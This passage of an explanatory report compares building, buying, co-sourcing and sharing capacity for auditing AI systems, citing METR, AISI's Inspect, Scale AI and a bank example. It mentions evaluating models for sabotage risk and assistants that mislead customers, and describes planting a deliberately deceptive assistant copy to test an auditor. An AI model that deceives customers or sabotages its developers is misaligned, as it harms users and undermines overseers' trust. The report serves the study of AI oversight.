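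Gomez and colleagues think co-sourcing offers the best balance. A chief audit executive, a senior employee who answers to the board, would plan the audits and could keep the most sensitive material from outside specialists. To show how needs change, they cite the British online bank Monzo, which outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then co-sourced it, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. That order makes sense for a growing company, but one bank's history is weak evidence for AI developers. Methods for auditing banks are well established, so Monzo could hire people who already knew the job.

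The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and co-sourcing probably can't achieve all its good ratings at once. Gomez and colleagues' own example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. This reduced the risk of a leak but required METR to take more on trust. A developer that co-sources its audits faces this trade-off each time it decides what the specialists may see.

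If a developer bought an evaluator and promised to preserve its independence, the promise would probably fail, for reasons Williamson explains. A company that buys a supplier could in theory let it run as before and intervene only when that would help. But the owner controls the accounts and decides what counts as a good reason to intervene, and nobody can easily prove that it broke its word. An evaluator owned by a developer would be in the same position if it found something embarrassing. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it reportedly considered, Goodfire would have become a better-equipped internal team and the public would have had one fewer outside evaluator.

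A developer should build the capacity that its own board and engineers rely on, and use outsiders for findings it wants others to believe.

### What a non-profit evaluator should own

An evaluator's product is its skill in designing tests and judging their results. If it bought that skill from another firm, it would have little of its own to offer. Secret test questions are also worth owning, because a supplier could sell similar ones to the developer under audit.

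Software is different. Apollo Research had its own framework for running evaluations but gave it up after a three-month trial of Inspect, the AI Security Institute's framework. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure environments for testing agents. The institute is advertising its own product, but Apollo switched even though it had already built its own framework. Apollo's engineers now build all their new evaluations on Inspect.

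The break-even rule works less well for an evaluator than for a bank because developers decide how many audits the evaluator can do. Suppose donors give an evaluator $5 million a year for a team that can assess five models. Each assessment costs $1 million if five developers cooperate and $2.5 million if only two do. The evaluator can reduce the risk of paying for idle staff by hiring people who can also do research on open-weight models between assessments, and by using contractors for busy periods instead of more permanent staff.

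### What governments can build

In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. The two would design tests together. Developers could then volunteer to have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with governments. Scale argued that without such outside testing, governments would have to build their own test infrastructure, "a costly and time-consuming project" that was unlikely to keep up with demand. Scale had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was offering its own testing as the alternative.

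Scale argued that without such outside testing, governments would have to build their own test infrastructure, "a costly and time-consuming project" that was unlikely to keep up with demand. Scale was offering itself as the alternative, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

The British government built its own capacity. Its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had no precedent to follow when it started in 2023, but was running evaluations by its first anniversary. The institute says it took two years to build its full technical system. Its director reports in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had also revealed dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards against biological misuse. According to DSIT, the ministry responsible for it, the institute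 has access agreements with the major developers.

These accounts come from the institute and its ministry, but they are enough to test Scale's claim. Building was costly, since the government initially committed £100 million. It was also slower than hiring a firm with tests ready to run, though the institute produced useful results long before it had finished building. Scale was probably right about demand. The institute checked 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, and could not also check every product that banks and hospitals build on those models.

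The two sides also considered different tests. Scale mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding, where many customers need similar tests and a supplier can spread the cost among them. The UK institute concentrated on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, where a government may need to use secret information and change its questions quickly. By Williamson's reasoning, a government should buy general tests but build its own when they require secret information.

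Both governments use more than one approach. Beaumont says the UK institute worked with the testing firm Gray Swan on an exercise that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. NIST reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the body that partnered with Scale, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes an option between building and buying, in which the US Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres work for the government over long periods, so they can keep specialised staff and learn from repeated work. FAS also warns that a recent executive order relies on "trusted partners" without established criteria for who qualifies. A government will struggle to buy good tests if it has no criteria for judging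 whether a tester is competent.

### What organisations can share, and why sharing fails

Sharing works best for things that cost a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. Inspect Evals offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. The institute's Engineering Playbook adds guidance and some code for the less visible work, such as isolating dangerous tests, recording calls to developers' models and running very large open-weight models. Organisations can adopt one part without the others.

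Trained interpretability tools are also easy to share if the model is open-weight. The full set of sparse autoencoders in the earlier example would cost one university about $158,000 in GPU rent, but ten universities studying the same model could split the bill and pay about $15,800 each. A set for a closed model would be much less useful to share, because only people with access to the model's activations could use it.

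Joint teams can share knowledge that nobody could write down. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a team with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health. Testing whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon requires people who know about such weapons, and few AI evaluators do. Funders can also pool money. UK AISI and its partners have raised £27 million for the Alignment Project, which chose its first 60 research projects in February 2026.

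Such arrangements are prone to free riding. Suppose ten banks would each gain $50,000 from a common set of loan scenarios that costs $200,000 to write. No bank would pay for the set alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay $20,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. Each would do even better by letting the others pay. If six did so, the remaining four would each have to pay $50,000, as much as they stood to gain, and the project would probably collapse. The British government solved this problem for Inspect by paying for it and letting everyone use it. The banks could instead restrict the scenarios to members who had paid.

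Restricting access doesn't keep a test secret for long if there are many members. If each of ten banks has a 2% chance of leaking the scenarios in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. One leak could spoil the test for all of them. The banks would do better to share the software, the grading rules and some of the scenarios, while each keeps other scenarios to itself.

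Shared tests can also lead every evaluator to make the same error. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they all use the same scenarios and those scenarios don't cover the fault, all three miss it, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that results are hard to compare when assessors design their tests differently. Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running a common set of tests for comparison, then adding their own tests with a different judge model.

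### The least a buyer needs

A buyer of audits needs at least one employee who can recognize bad work and has the authority to reject it. At a developer, Gomez and colleagues would give this job to the chief audit executive. At the bank, one specialist could do it half-time, as long as that person reports to someone other than the manager who launched the assistant.

Before the work starts, this employee has to decide what counts as deception, which results would make the bank withdraw the assistant, and what the contractor must hand over. The bank should insist on receiving the prompts, transcripts, grading rules and software settings. Without them, it can't check the result or give the work to another firm.

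Afterwards, the employee should repeat part of the test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to the threshold for a decision. It reports that replication often reveals scoring errors or answers that change with small differences in wording. If the contractor found that the assistant misled customers in 0.9% of conversations and the bank's limit was 1%, the employee should rerun the scenarios with slightly different wording before accepting the result.

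The bank can also test the contractor. It could instruct one copy of the assistant to deny a particular fee, and include that copy among the versions the contractor examines. If the contractor misses the fault, the bank learns of a weakness that a sales presentation wouldn't reveal. One planted fault may be enough to expose a careless firm, but comparing two good firms would take more.

An employee who only reads other people's reports will gradually lose their auditing skills, so they should run at least part of an audit every year. The bank also needs a second person who knows enough to take over, because the employee may leave for a better-paid job.

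A bank that buys its audits still has to pay an employee to judge them. If that takes half the time of a specialist who costs $250,000 a year, it adds $125,000 a year to the cost of buying. The break-even point between buying and building then falls from 6 audits a year to 4.75, leaving aside delay and the loss of a supplier.

The bank could also co-source. Suppose it employs one full-time specialist, spends $50,000 a year on software and training, and pays a contractor $50,000 per audit for the work the specialist can't do. Each audit also has the usual $20,000 in other costs. On these invented figures, co-sourcing is the cheapest choice between 3.5 and 6 audits a year. At four audits, it costs $580,000, while buying costs $605,000 and building costs $680,000. The $25,000 saving over buying is too small to decide the matter, but co-sourcing also gives the bank a full-time employee who knows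 its assistant and will still be there if the contractor leaves.
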